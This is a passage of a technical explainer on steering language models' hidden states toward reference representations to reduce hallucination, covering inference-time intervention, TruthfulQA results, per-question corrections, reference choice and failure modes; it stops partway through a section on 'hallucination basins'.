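# Steering a language model's hidden states toward a reference to reduce hallucinations

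## Hallucination, hidden states and the basic steering procedure

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, selecting one, appending it and repeating. The procedure is the same whether the resulting sentence is true or false, and false sentences are as fluent as true ones. *Hallucination* usually means fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source supplied with a question.

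Activation steering is one way to try to reduce hallucination. While the model writes, a researcher alters the intermediate numbers it computes before producing each word, typically moving them toward the average recorded when the model processed truthful answers. The model's weights, the billions of parameters set during training, stay fixed, so the method needs no retraining, and an operator can adjust it or switch it off for each request.

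An answer can be a hallucination under one half of the definition but not the other. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a survey of 116 works, gives the example of a model asked who holds an office today when the passage it was given names the previous holder. Copying that name would be faithful to the passage but factually wrong, while giving the newer name would be correct but unsupported by the passage. Which answer counts as a hallucination depends on what the user wanted. Researchers have not settled on a definition. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They would reserve the word for confident errors, which excludes answers hedged with "I'm not sure, but maybe".

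Any figure for how often models hallucinate therefore needs a stated denominator. For example, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in law, health, software engineering and other fields. In early December 2026, the model with the best net score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. Under the benchmark's scoring rule (Artificial Analysis, 2025), a correct answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. This implies that the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the roughly 21% it did not get right. Artificial Analysis uses the term "hallucination rate" only for this second fraction, wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. The lowest rate on its list is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. A low rate mostly indicates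 that a model declines to answer when it does not know.

Hallucination rates are higher in harder settings. On *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of 950 multi-turn conversations, Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.5 hallucinated in more than 30% of cases with web search and in 60% without it.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

Surveys classify the causes of hallucination in different ways. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), for example, groups them by whether they arise in the training data, during training or when the model is used. For steering, it is more useful to group them by what information was available to the model when it answered.

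Sometimes a model hallucinates because it lacks the fact, either because the event happened after training or because the training text mentioned it too rarely for the model to learn it. Editing the model's activations will not produce a date that it never stored. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) concludes that such errors call for outside knowledge or more training, whereas editing activations may help when the model does know the answer. In an intermediate case, the right answer is one of several candidates and the model clearly prefers none of them. The paper considers an internal fix possible but unlikely in that case.

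In other cases the fact was in the prompt and the model ignored it, or the model went beyond what the prompt contained. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports on 35 models that were given a document and asked trap questions about things it never mentions. With documents of about 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 17 of the 35 made up answers to more than a quarter of the trap questions, even at each model's most favourable settings. At 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%. Outside knowledge would not have helped, since the correct response was to point out that the document does not contain the answer.

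A wrong answer may also be a misconception that the model learned from people. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call these answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that are likely continuations given the model's training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The smallest version answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. In 2021, larger models were generally less truthful on such questions, as one would expect if they had become better at reproducing what people write. Such a model may well have learned the correct answer too, because many web pages explain that the belief about mirrors is a superstition.

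A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model lacks a fact or has it but failed to use it. Kim and colleagues propose a test to separate the two cases. They rephrase the question, vary the instructions or change the sampling settings, without adding information, and check whether any version brings out the right answer. If one does, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. The labels become fairly stable after about ten paraphrases. The label "confabulation" remains provisional, since another paraphrase might bring out the right answer. It also doesn't distinguish a missing fact from a misconception that survives every rewording. Still, when Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 existing methods, those meant to correct errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

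Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found a similar split for steering itself in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They separated questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, but got wrong under a different prompt, from questions that it consistently got wrong. Steering reduced errors on known facts by up to 22%, which left most of them uncorrected, and errors on unknown facts by less than 8%. The researchers used steering to check their sorting, and assumed from the start that it cannot supply an absent fact, so the result is not quite independent proof of that assumption.

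### What goes on inside the model

A language model first splits text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023 and which much of the early work used, each list has 4,096 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in LLaMA-7B, and every layer revises them. The list for one token at one layer is the *hidden state*, written h. "Activations" is the general word for hidden states and the other numbers the model computes along the way.

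Each layer contains *attention heads* followed by a small network called a multilayer perceptron. The heads work in parallel, with 32 per layer in LLaMA-7B. Each head weighs the tokens so far, gathers information mainly from those with the most weight, and produces 128 numbers for the current token. A matrix then converts these 128 numbers back to the full 4,096. The multilayer perceptron works on each token separately.

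Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and perceptron to the hidden state and passes the sum to the next layer. This running total is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, a steering vector added at a middle layer reaches every later layer. Through the attention heads, it can also affect how the model processes later tokens.

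Researchers read the stream with *probes*. A probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, or in the output of one head, and squashes it into a value between 0 and 1. To train a truth probe, researchers record activations on answers labelled true or false, then adjust the weights until the probe's output matches the labels as well as possible. If the probe then does well on examples not used in training, the activations contain information about truth that simple arithmetic can extract. A separate experiment is needed to find out whether the model uses that information when it chooses its words.

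### Two ways to move a hidden state

A list of numbers is also a point in space, and steering means moving the point. There are two basic ways to do it:

h' = h + λv

h' = (1 − λ)h + λr

Here h is the hidden state before the edit and h' is the state after it. The *reference representation* r is the target state, for instance the average hidden state over many truthful answers. The *steering vector* v is a direction, often the average state for truthful answers minus the average for hallucinated ones. The *steering strength* λ sets how far the state moves. The first formula adds the same displacement to every state, and the second mixes each state with r.

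Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers. A set of labelled examples gives an average of (3, 4) for truthful answers and (1, 3) for hallucinated ones. Then r = (3, 4) and v = (3, 4) − (1, 3) = (2, 1). Take λ = 0.5 and a hidden state h = (1, 2). Addition gives (1, 2) + 0.5 × (2, 1) = (2, 2.5). Mixing gives 0.5 × (1, 2) + 0.5 × (3, 4) = (2, 3). On this state the two edits nearly agree. They part ways on others:

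| Hidden state before | After addition, h + 0.5v | After mixing, 0.5h + 0.5r |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 2.5) | (2, 3) |
| (3, 4), already at the reference | (4, 4.5) | (3, 4) |
| (5, 0) | (6, 0.5) | (4, 2) |

Addition pushes the state that was already at the reference past it, while mixing leaves it unchanged. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of additive steering, because the edit ignores how much of the desired behaviour the model already shows. Mixing does account for this. The second formula can be rewritten as h' = h + λ(r − h), so the displacement grows with the state's distance from the reference and is zero at the reference.

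Mixing also has a drawback, because it shrinks the differences between states. In the table, the states (1, 2) and (5, 0) start (4, −2) apart. Addition preserves that difference, while mixing reduces it to (2, −1). In general, mixing multiplies the difference by 1 − λ. Such differences contain whatever distinguishes a question about Paris from one about Rome. At λ = 1, the state at that point in the model equals r for every question.

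Contrastive activation addition, introduced by Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, is a simple example of the additive edit. They used multiple-choice questions with one option showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. Most of the questions came from existing Anthropic test sets, but OpenAI's GPT-4 generated the ones on hallucination. The researchers ran each question through the model twice, once with each answer letter at the end. The steering vector is the difference between the two hidden states at the answer letter, averaged over all the questions. During generation, they added it to the residual stream at one layer, for every token after the user's prompt. One of their vectors pointed toward hallucination, so they subtracted it to reduce hallucination. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, subtraction lowered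 the average probability of the hallucinated option on 50 held-out questions from 0.54 to 0.42, while addition raised it to 0.78, about twice as large a change.

### Inference-time intervention

The procedure that most later work followed is slightly older. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Inference-Time Intervention*. On TruthfulQA, they found that probes reading LLaMA-7B's activations distinguished true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model gave true answers when asked. They reasoned that if the activations contained this information, one might be able to push the model into using it.

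TruthfulQA was both the source of labelled answers and the test. Lin and colleagues designed its 817 questions so that some people would answer them falsely. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and proverbs. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would score 100%. Judges therefore also rate whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The joint score used by Li and colleagues multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, which gives a model that always declines a score of zero. A person with internet access gave truthful answers 94% of the time and answers that were both truthful and informative 87% of the time. The best model of 2021 scored 58% and 21% on the same measures.

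The procedure begins with the benchmark's questions, each of which has several true and several false reference answers. Matching the questions with these answers gave 5,918 pairs, each labeled true or false. Li and colleagues ran each pair through the model and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, where the head can draw on the whole question and answer.

They then trained one probe per head, 1,024 in all, on four fifths of the recorded pairs and tested them on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance. The best one, for a head in the 14th layer, classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly. The team ranked the heads by this accuracy and kept the top 48, reasoning that editing irrelevant heads would disturb the model without making it more truthful. Editing all heads at once gave a best joint score of 35.4%, compared with 42.3% for selected heads, which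 supports their choice.

The method needs a direction for each selected head. One option is to use the probe's weights, which define the direction along which the probe separates true from false answers. Another is to subtract the head's average output on false answers from its average output on true ones. These directions can differ considerably if the true and false outputs form long, slanted clouds, because the line that best separates the clouds need not be perpendicular to the line joining their centres. In the experiment, the difference of averages gave a joint score of 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe weights. A random direction gave 31.2%, barely above the unsteered model's 30.5%. The final method therefore uses the probes only to choose where to intervene, and takes the steering direction from the difference of averages.

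The team then scaled the shift for each head, because outputs vary widely in some heads and hardly at all in others, and a shift of fixed length would be negligible for some and extreme for others. They measured the standard deviation σ of each head's outputs along its direction and moved the output by λσ, where λ is the strength (α in their notation). The 42.3% result used λ = 20. Although this is a shift of twenty standard deviations, the edit changes under 5% of the heads, and random directions at the same strength left the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

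Finally, the edit goes in while the model writes, and again for each new token until the answer is complete. Let a be the output of a head, θ its truthful direction with length one, and Q the matrix that converts the output back to the width of the residual stream. Leaving out the perceptron, a layer with the intervention computes

h_next = h + Σ Q(a + λσθ)

where the sum runs over the heads of the layer and θ is zero for heads that the team did not select. Multiplying out the bracket separates the ordinary computation, h + ΣQa, from an extra term, λΣQσθ. Nothing in the extra term depends on the question or on the words written so far. For all the work on individual heads, the method amounts to the additive edit h' = h + λv, with one constant v = ΣQσθ per layer. That makes it almost free to run. One can even store the vector permanently in the model's bias terms, constants that the model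 adds anyway, although strictly speaking this edits the parameters. It also means that the model receives the same push whether it was about to get the answer right or wrong.

With this recipe, LLaMA-7B's joint score on TruthfulQA rose 11.8 points, from 30.5% to 42.3%. Truthfulness alone rose 13.5 points, so the improvement did not come mainly from declining to answer. The model's general language ability got worse. Its cross-entropy on ordinary web text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, rose from 2.16 to 2.41. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, the unsteered model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about nine equally likely tokens, and the steered model among about eleven.

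There are several reasons not to read too much into this 2023 result. The model was small and weak even for its day. The directions and the test scores came from different halves of a single question set, which was built around one kind of error. The same directions produced smaller gains on other question sets. On Natural Questions, for example, where the model only had to rank a true answer above a plausible false one, the score rose from 46.6% to 51.3%. The results also varied between runs. The appendix lists a standard deviation of 0.0495 for the joint score, probably as a fraction, which would make it about five percentage points. In a separate comparison where each method could use 5% of the questions, putting worked examples in the prompt gave a joint score of 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering and 51.4% for both together.

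Li and colleagues printed individual answers with and without steering. Among 22 questions about superstitions, steering turned eight false answers true and no true answer false. For example, the steered model said that smashing a mirror leaves broken pieces. Among 17 questions about weather, steering corrected five answers, made one true answer false and left ten false. When asked where it never stops raining, the unsteered model named the rain forest and the steered model named the desert, while the reference answer is nowhere. One of the five corrected answers avoided a falsehood only by not answering the question. When asked which cities get more rain than Seattle, the steered model replied that Seattle gets about 36 inches a year. The difference between the two categories is what one would expect if steering helps against learned misconceptions and does little for missing facts, but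 39 questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Later work has changed most of the choices in this procedure. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, edit the residual stream instead of selected heads. Other work varies the layers and token positions, or replaces the constant vector with projections, rotations and other edits that depend on the current hidden state. Huang surveys many of these edits.

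Steering still requires access to the model's activations. Huang lists the access that different ways of reducing hallucination require. Searching for evidence or revising a draft requires only a text interface, reweighting candidate words requires the model's token scores, and steering requires hooks into the computation to read hidden states and write altered ones back. Most commercial interfaces don't provide these hooks, so an outside user of Claude or Gemini cannot steer it this way, although the company that runs the model could. Everyone else has to use models with public weights. The steering experiments of Li and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues, and Simhi and colleagues all used open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

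## Choosing the reference representation

Anything a steering edit adds to an answer must come from the reference or from what the model has already computed, so the choice of reference limits which wrong answers steering could correct, even if the rest of the procedure works well. The main candidates are an average over many truthful answers, a correction that a small trained network predicts for each question, a hidden state recorded while the model reads the correct answer, and the model's own current state. Researchers have also used content-free prompts, images, the default assistant persona, supplied passages and high confidence as targets.

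### The average over truthful answers

To compute this reference, a researcher needs questions with known right and wrong answers. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) describes a recent version of the method for questions with one best answer and several incorrect ones. The researcher puts each answer after its question, runs the text through the model and averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens only. For each question, they subtract the average for the incorrect answers from the average for the best answer. The steering vector v is the unweighted mean of these differences across all questions.

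The subtraction removes what true and false answers have in common, such as being short English replies. The mixing formula uses the plain truthful average r, which still contains these shared features.

The number of examples matters too. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises an early method called *activation addition*. This method takes a single pair of prompts and subtracts the hidden states for one from those for the other, so any accidental difference between them goes into the vector. Averaging over many pairs cancels accidental differences that vary from pair to pair, but not those that recur.

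Some reference representations can be built without an answer key. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) gives the model the same question twice, changing only a phrase that tells it what kind of person to be, such as an honest one. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request for an accurate summary of an event with a request to make up plausible details about it. Such pairs are easy to produce, but they show how the model behaves when told to be honest or to invent, and models usually hallucinate without being told to invent anything.

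### What an average can contain

Suppose that the difference between a truthful and a hallucinated answer to question i is d_i = s + u_i. Here s is the part common to all the questions, and u_i is the part peculiar to question i, including the fact that makes its answer correct. The average over N questions is

v = s + (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_N) / N

Averaging over N questions keeps the common part s at full size and shrinks each question's own part to 1/N of its size. If the individual parts are about equally long and point in unrelated directions, their combined length in the average is about 1/√N of the original length of one part. With 400 questions, roughly half of TruthfulQA, the combined length is about a twentieth of one part's. Any one question's fact is scaled down to 0.25% of its original size, and facts from outside the set are not included at all.

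Averaging keeps whatever the truthful answers share and the false ones lack. On TruthfulQA, this is largely a way of answering: denying a false premise, describing the literal outcome, or declining to answer. In *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted 56 questions, out of 817, that call for an uninformative answer such as "I have no comment". An average that includes such answers will contain some caution.

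We can reach the same conclusion without assuming anything about how hidden states decompose. The average is fixed before anyone asks a question, and it is the same for every question. Suppose a user asks when two obscure bridges opened, and the answers are 1911 and 1934. One fixed vector cannot push the model toward 1911 for the first bridge and 1934 for the second unless the model's own states already differ in a way that leads to those years. The vector can therefore change how the model uses a fact it has stored, but it cannot supply the fact.

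The vector can still correct misconceptions such as the one about broken mirrors, even though it contains nothing about mirrors. If the model has also stored the plain fact, a general push toward literal answers can be enough to make that fact the more likely continuation.

### A correction for each question

An average works badly when the differences between questions are large compared with what they share. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) checked this in *TruthFlow* by plotting the shift from the wrong to the right answer for individual TruthfulQA questions in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Many shifts followed the overall trend, but others pointed in different directions, and some went against it. The plot is weak evidence because it shows only two of several thousand dimensions. Their benchmark results are more persuasive, since inference-time intervention, which uses fixed vectors, made four of the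 six models they tested less truthful than no steering.

TruthFlow replaces the fixed vector with one that a trained network predicts from the question. Wang and colleagues used 408 TruthfulQA questions for training, each with its best answer and one incorrect answer. For each question they recorded h_q, the hidden state at the question's last token, and d_q, the average hidden state over the correct answer's tokens minus the average over the incorrect answer's tokens. They then trained the network to map h_q to d_q.

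TruthFlow estimates the correction for a question by *flow matching*, a technique from image generation. During training, it picks a point on the straight line between the question's hidden state h_q and its correction d_q, z_t = (1 − t)h_q + t·d_q, with t between 0 and 1. It trains a network to approximate d_q − h_q, the velocity from h_q to d_q, at that point. For a new question, TruthFlow starts at the question's state and follows the predicted velocity from t = 0 to t = 1. The end point is the estimated correction, which it adds at every token position in one layer. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists TruthFlow as a method that adapts to the current state but does not vary its correction from token to token.

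Wang and colleagues filter the correction before adding it, because they consider the raw differences "noisy" and full of information specific to the question. They find the directions along which the training corrections vary most, and keep only the part of the new correction that lies along the top 10 to 20. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the unfiltered correction raised the share of truthful answers from 52.3% to 53.6%, while the filtered one raised it to 64.8%. In Gemma 2, the unfiltered correction produced about half the gain of the filtered one. The useful part of a correction thus seems to lie mostly in directions that many questions share, which probably encode a manner of answering rather than a particular date or name.

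Across the six models, TruthFlow raised truthfulness on the held-out half of TruthfulQA by 2.5 to 12.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues then trained it on all of TruthfulQA and tested it with Llama 3 on three other question sets. Truthfulness rose from 36.7% to 36.8% on HaluEval, from 57.8% to 58.0% on Natural Questions and from 64.0% to 64.9% on TriviaQA. On the 3,610 Natural Questions items, the gain was about eight answers, though Wang and colleagues describe the generalisation as remarkable. TruthFlow did better than inference-time intervention, which lowered all three scores.

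Near-zero transfer is to be expected, given the argument about averages. A predicted correction depends only on the question's hidden state and the small network's weights. If neither contains the year a bridge opened, the correction won't either. The network can select the available direction that suits a question, which helps when the model has the right answer but favours a popular wrong one.

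Query-routed activation editing, the method of Liao and colleagues, keeps the global average and learns to adjust it. It first chooses which attention heads to edit for each question. During training, a head scores highly if its average outputs on the question's true and false answers are far apart relative to the spread within each group, and a small network learns to predict that score for new questions. A second network then adjusts the global vector. Its reward for an answer is

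β log [ P(answer with the adjusted vector) / P(answer with the global vector) ]

where β is a constant. Training pushes the reward for true answers above that for false ones, and then the reward for the best answer above that for the other true ones.

Their experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct separate the contributions of the global vector, the choice of heads and the adjustment. The table gives the joint score for truthfulness and informativeness:

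| Vector and heads | Joint score on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| No steering | 62.0% |
| Global vector, random heads | 65.8% |
| Global vector, fixed heads chosen by probes | 69.0% |
| Global vector, heads chosen for each question | 74.2% |
| Adjusted vector, heads chosen for each question | 85.1% |

Random heads produced more than half of the gain that the usual fixed heads did. Adjusting the vector added almost 11 points to what choosing the heads could achieve.

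Transfer to other datasets was again weaker. On multiple-choice questions, training on TruthfulQA improved accuracy by 24.2 points on TruthfulQA, 5.2 on Natural Questions and 3.7 on TriviaQA. Training on Natural Questions improved accuracy on that dataset by 17.2 points. Even that gain doesn't show that steering supplied missing facts, because a multiple-choice test includes the correct answer and the model only has to select it. Where a dataset had a single standard answer per question, GPT-4 wrote additional true versions, so a network could learn to favour GPT-4's phrasing. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that ranking answers by truth may not work for questions whose answers nobody can verify.

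Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, take a middle course between one vector and an unrestricted prediction. They compute the true-minus-false difference for each training question, sort the differences into clusters and keep each cluster's centre c_j as a prototype. For a new question with hidden state h, the vector is

v(h) = w_1(h)c_1 + … + w_K(h)c_K + Uβ(h)

The weights w_j add up to one and depend on how well each prototype suits the question. The columns of U are the main directions in which the training differences vary. A small network predicts the coefficients β(h) of a further adjustment along these directions.

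In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the full method raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 48.4% to 54.3%. Using one global vector instead of a question-specific one, with the same rule for when to steer, raised it to 50.9%, about two fifths of the full improvement. The gap between the two methods is 14 answers on a test half of 409 questions, the size Wang and colleagues used. The full method gained more in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it raised truthfulness from 45.5% to 62.4%, compared with 54.8% for TruthFlow.

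Comparing scores across papers is not a reliable way to rank these methods. All three groups tested unsteered Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, but reported truthfulness of 52.3%, 69.5% and 45.5%. These differences are larger than most of the gains from steering.

### A reference that contains the answer

If the model's existing computation can't supply a missing fact, one can put the fact into the reference. Chang and Yasin (2025) did this in *Fusion Steering* with Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model. They took 500 prompts from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions, and kept the 260 that the model answered incorrectly. For each one, they gave the model the question and the correct answer and had it write an explanation. They then ran all three through the model and averaged the hidden states over the answer and explanation tokens to get one reference r per layer.

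The model next answered the question alone while the method moved its hidden states toward the reference. Chang and Yasin describe two settings: γ scales the shift, and α blends the shifted state with the original. Multiplying out their formulas gives

h' = h + αγ(r − μ)

where μ is the average hidden state over the tokens at that layer. Only the product αγ matters, so it plays the part of the steering strength λ. The edit moves the average state toward r, as mixing would, while preserving the differences between tokens, as addition would.

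They tested two versions: full-layer steering, which used one setting for all 26 layers, and segmented steering, which used separate settings for early, middle and late layers. For both, they tuned the settings on each question over five trials to get the best combination of fluency and word overlap with the correct answer. Under a strict rubric, full-layer steering answered 24 of 260 questions correctly (9.2%) and segmented steering answered 34 (13.1%). The unsteered model scored 0% because they had selected only questions it got wrong. A more lenient measure gave 3.5% without steering, 16.2% with full-layer steering and 25.4% with segmented steering, but half of that measure is the same word overlap they used to tune the settings.

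Taking the reference from the correct answer is impractical because a deployed system doesn't have that answer, and if it did, it could simply print it. The method also uses the answer to choose its settings, so an operator who obtained a reference would still have nothing to tune the strengths against. Chang and Yasin acknowledge that such references are often unavailable or incomplete in deployment. A system with a retrieved document could record the reference from the document instead, but it could also put the document in the prompt, which needs no access to hidden states.

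The objection doesn't apply to TruthFlow, query-routed editing or FineSteer, because they don't use the correct answer to the question they are answering. Like any trained classifier, they are trained on correct answers to one set of questions and then tested on different ones.

Fusion Steering is still a useful experiment because it shows how hard it is to convey a fact through an average state. Although both the reference and the tuning used the correct answer, 226 of the 260 responses were not fully correct. Averaging over tokens has much the same effect as averaging over questions. If the answer is one token and the explanation has 50, the answer's state makes up about 2% of the reference. When asked which university gave the artist El Anatsui an honorary doctorate in 2016, the unsteered model answered the University of London. Full-layer steering changed this to MIT, and only segmented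 steering produced the correct answer, Harvard. Chang and Yasin suggest that the full-layer edit may lead the model to related but wrong entities. The 34 fully correct responses don't prove that steering supplied facts the model lacked, because the model may have stored some of those answers and failed to retrieve them.

### The current state as an anchor

Dynamic contextual orthogonalization needs no labelled answers. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations as Orthogonal Noise*, take the residual stream entering a layer as the reference, on the theory that it summarises what the model has gathered from the context so far. They rescale it to a direction c of length one. They then split the output o of each attention head into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it:

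o_par = (o · c)c, o_perp = o − o_par

With c = (1, 0) and o = (3, 4), for example, the parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4). The ratio of the perpendicular part's length to that of the whole output is 4/5, or 0.8. The method computes this ratio for every head in the layer and counts how many standard deviations z each head lies above the layer's mean. It then multiplies the perpendicular part by

k = 1 / (1 + exp(β(z − τ)))

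where τ is the tolerance and β sets how sharply the damping begins. A head well below the tolerance keeps nearly all of its perpendicular part. A head exactly at the tolerance keeps half, which in the example would change (3, 4) to (3, 2).

The theory behind this is doubtful. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B's residual stream, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical ratio above 0.999. A head that adds a new, correct fact may therefore look just like one that adds an error. Huang similarly objects that useful new evidence may be perpendicular to an old belief. The score is also relative to the other heads in the layer, so some head will always stand out, whether or not the model is about to hallucinate.

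The results are better than this reasoning might suggest, mainly when the model has a passage to follow. On Natural Questions, Zhao and colleagues tested the Llama 3 models with and without retrieved passages. NQ-Swap passages contain a false answer in place of the true one, and the model scores by following the passage. The TruthfulQA figure is the share of questions on which the model ranks the best answer first.

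| Test | Llama-3-8B, before and after | Llama-3-70B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions with passages | 69.7%, 75.0% | 71.1%, 79.5% |
| Natural Questions without passages | 29.0%, 30.9% | 40.1%, 43.6% |
| NQ-Swap | 60.6%, 63.0% | 76.1%, 75.3% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 39.4%, 40.4% | 49.6%, 48.2% |

In the larger model, the method slightly reduced both agreement with altered passages and accuracy on questions about misconceptions. Zhao and colleagues used stricter settings for NQ-Swap and looser ones for questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the method still requires decisions about the task, even though it needs no labelled answers. They concede that the anchor is less well defined without context.

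In their main example, a passage describes a fictional company, Banana Inc., launching a "QuantumPhone". The unsteered model wrote about Apple and the iPhone 15. With the edit, it followed the context by repeating what the passage said. As with the passage that names a previous office-holder, this answer is right only if the user wants to know what the passage says.

### How a reference can be wrong

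A direction that separates true from false examples may separate them by something else. Topic can enter through simple miscounting. Suppose the calibration set has a question about law with three true answers and one false answer, and a question about weather with one true and three false. Write L and W for the parts of the hidden states that encode the topics, and T and F for the parts that encode true and false. Pooling all the answers gives a difference of averages of

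(3L + W)/4 + T − (L + 3W)/4 − F = (T − F) + (L − W)/2

so the supposed truth vector also pushes from weather toward law. Subtracting within each question first, as *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* does, leaves only T − F. A further test is to apply the vector to new subjects and kinds of text, and *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* includes both in its held-out prompts.

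Style is harder to remove because it can differ within every pair. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation. If the prompts for "young" mostly describe women and those for "old" mostly describe men, steering toward old age also changes the person's gender. The paper's remedy is to balance the pairs. For truthfulness, the corresponding risk is that true answers mostly deny something while false ones assert it. One can check for this with pairs that break the pattern. "Smashing a mirror does not bring bad luck" is a true denial, and "Smashing a mirror does not leave broken pieces" is a false one. A direction for truth should separate them, whereas a direction for denial will group them together. Huang recommends matched statements with reversed labels, along with paraphrases to test whether the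 direction depends on wording. Multiple-choice pairs are easier to make symmetrical, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, though a vector derived from answer letters may work less well for free writing.

The length of the reference text contributed to a failure in Fusion Steering. When asked in which episode a contestant entered a television show, the model under segmented steering produced a row of dots followed by "7..7..7.7.7". The correct answer was 7. Chang and Yasin attribute the repetition partly to the long explanation in the reference, which pushed the model to continue after answering. Matching the true and false examples for length, or comparing references built from short and long versions of the same true answer, would expose this kind of error.

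*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) shows that a steering vector built from a model's successes and failures can capture the output label instead of the reasoning. The paper studies logic rather than hallucination, but the same fault could affect any reference built by subtracting failures from successes. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to say whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, and it always answered that the statement follows. It even accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. The steering vector corrected every such error when the researchers applied it only to the kinds of problem that the model got wrong. When they applied it to the other kinds, which the model had been getting right 99.6% of the time, accuracy fell to 40.4% because the model now reported contradictions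 that weren't there.

The same thing could happen with truthfulness. If most true examples in a calibration set decline to answer and most false ones name something, the vector may encode declining. It will then perform well on questions where declining is correct. Applying it to questions that the model already answers correctly would reveal the problem. Yuan and Vlachos list balanced groups of successes and failures as one possible remedy.

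A reference can also lead the model to trust the wrong source. If a researcher records it while the model reads a false passage, the edit will push the model toward the falsehood, and measures of faithfulness to the passage will improve. Huang proposes pairing the same question with a verified update, a plausible but false update, and evidence too weak to settle it. The researcher records in advance which source should prevail. A good reference should lead the model to change its answer only when given the verified update.

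A model can state a common misconception very confidently, so a reference built from confident answers may lie close to confident errors. Testing for this requires a separate comparison, using matched examples of confident right answers, confident wrong answers and hesitant right answers. If the confident wrong answers lie closer to the reference than the hesitant right ones do, the reference tracks confidence rather than truth.

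### Which reference suits which cause

| Reference | The model lacks the fact | The model ignored or went beyond the prompt | The model learned a misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over truthful answers | Cannot supply the fact, but may encourage the model to decline | Little reason to expect help unless the examples include passages | Can favour a correct answer that the model has also stored |
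| Correction learned for each question | Cannot supply the fact for a new question | Depends on whether the training examples include passages | Strongest evidence: Wang and colleagues raised Llama 3's truthfulness from 52.3% to 64.8% |
| State containing the correct answer | Might supply it, but someone must already have the answer; 34 of 260 responses became correct | Could come from the passage, along with any errors in it | Could favour the correct answer, again only if someone has it |
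| Current residual stream | Cannot supply the fact | Strongest evidence: Zhao and colleagues raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy with passages from 71.1% to 79.5% | May reinforce the misconception; small gain in the 8B model and small loss in the 70B model |

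## The claim that hallucinating states collapse toward a default state

The references described so far are targets, but a reference can also be a state to avoid. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, propose using the average hidden state a model produces when its prompt contains almost no information, which can be computed without an answer key. They argue that when a model hallucinates, its hidden states stop reflecting the question and move toward this default, and that the later layers bring them closer still. If they are right, an operator could measure how close each hidden state comes to the default and steer away only those that come too close.

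### The default state and its basin

Cherukuri and Varshney compute the default from 1,000 uninformative prompts, such as an empty string, "The" or "Hello". In practice they use single tokens. At each layer they average the hidden states:

r = [h(x_1) + h(x_2) + … + h(x_1000)] / 1000

The *basin* at that layer is the ball of hidden states within distance R (the basin radius) of r. A state that enters the basin must stay inside at later layers, and every state inside must lead to the same next-token probabilities, whatever the prompt was. A larger radius includes more states, but some of them still depend on the prompt.

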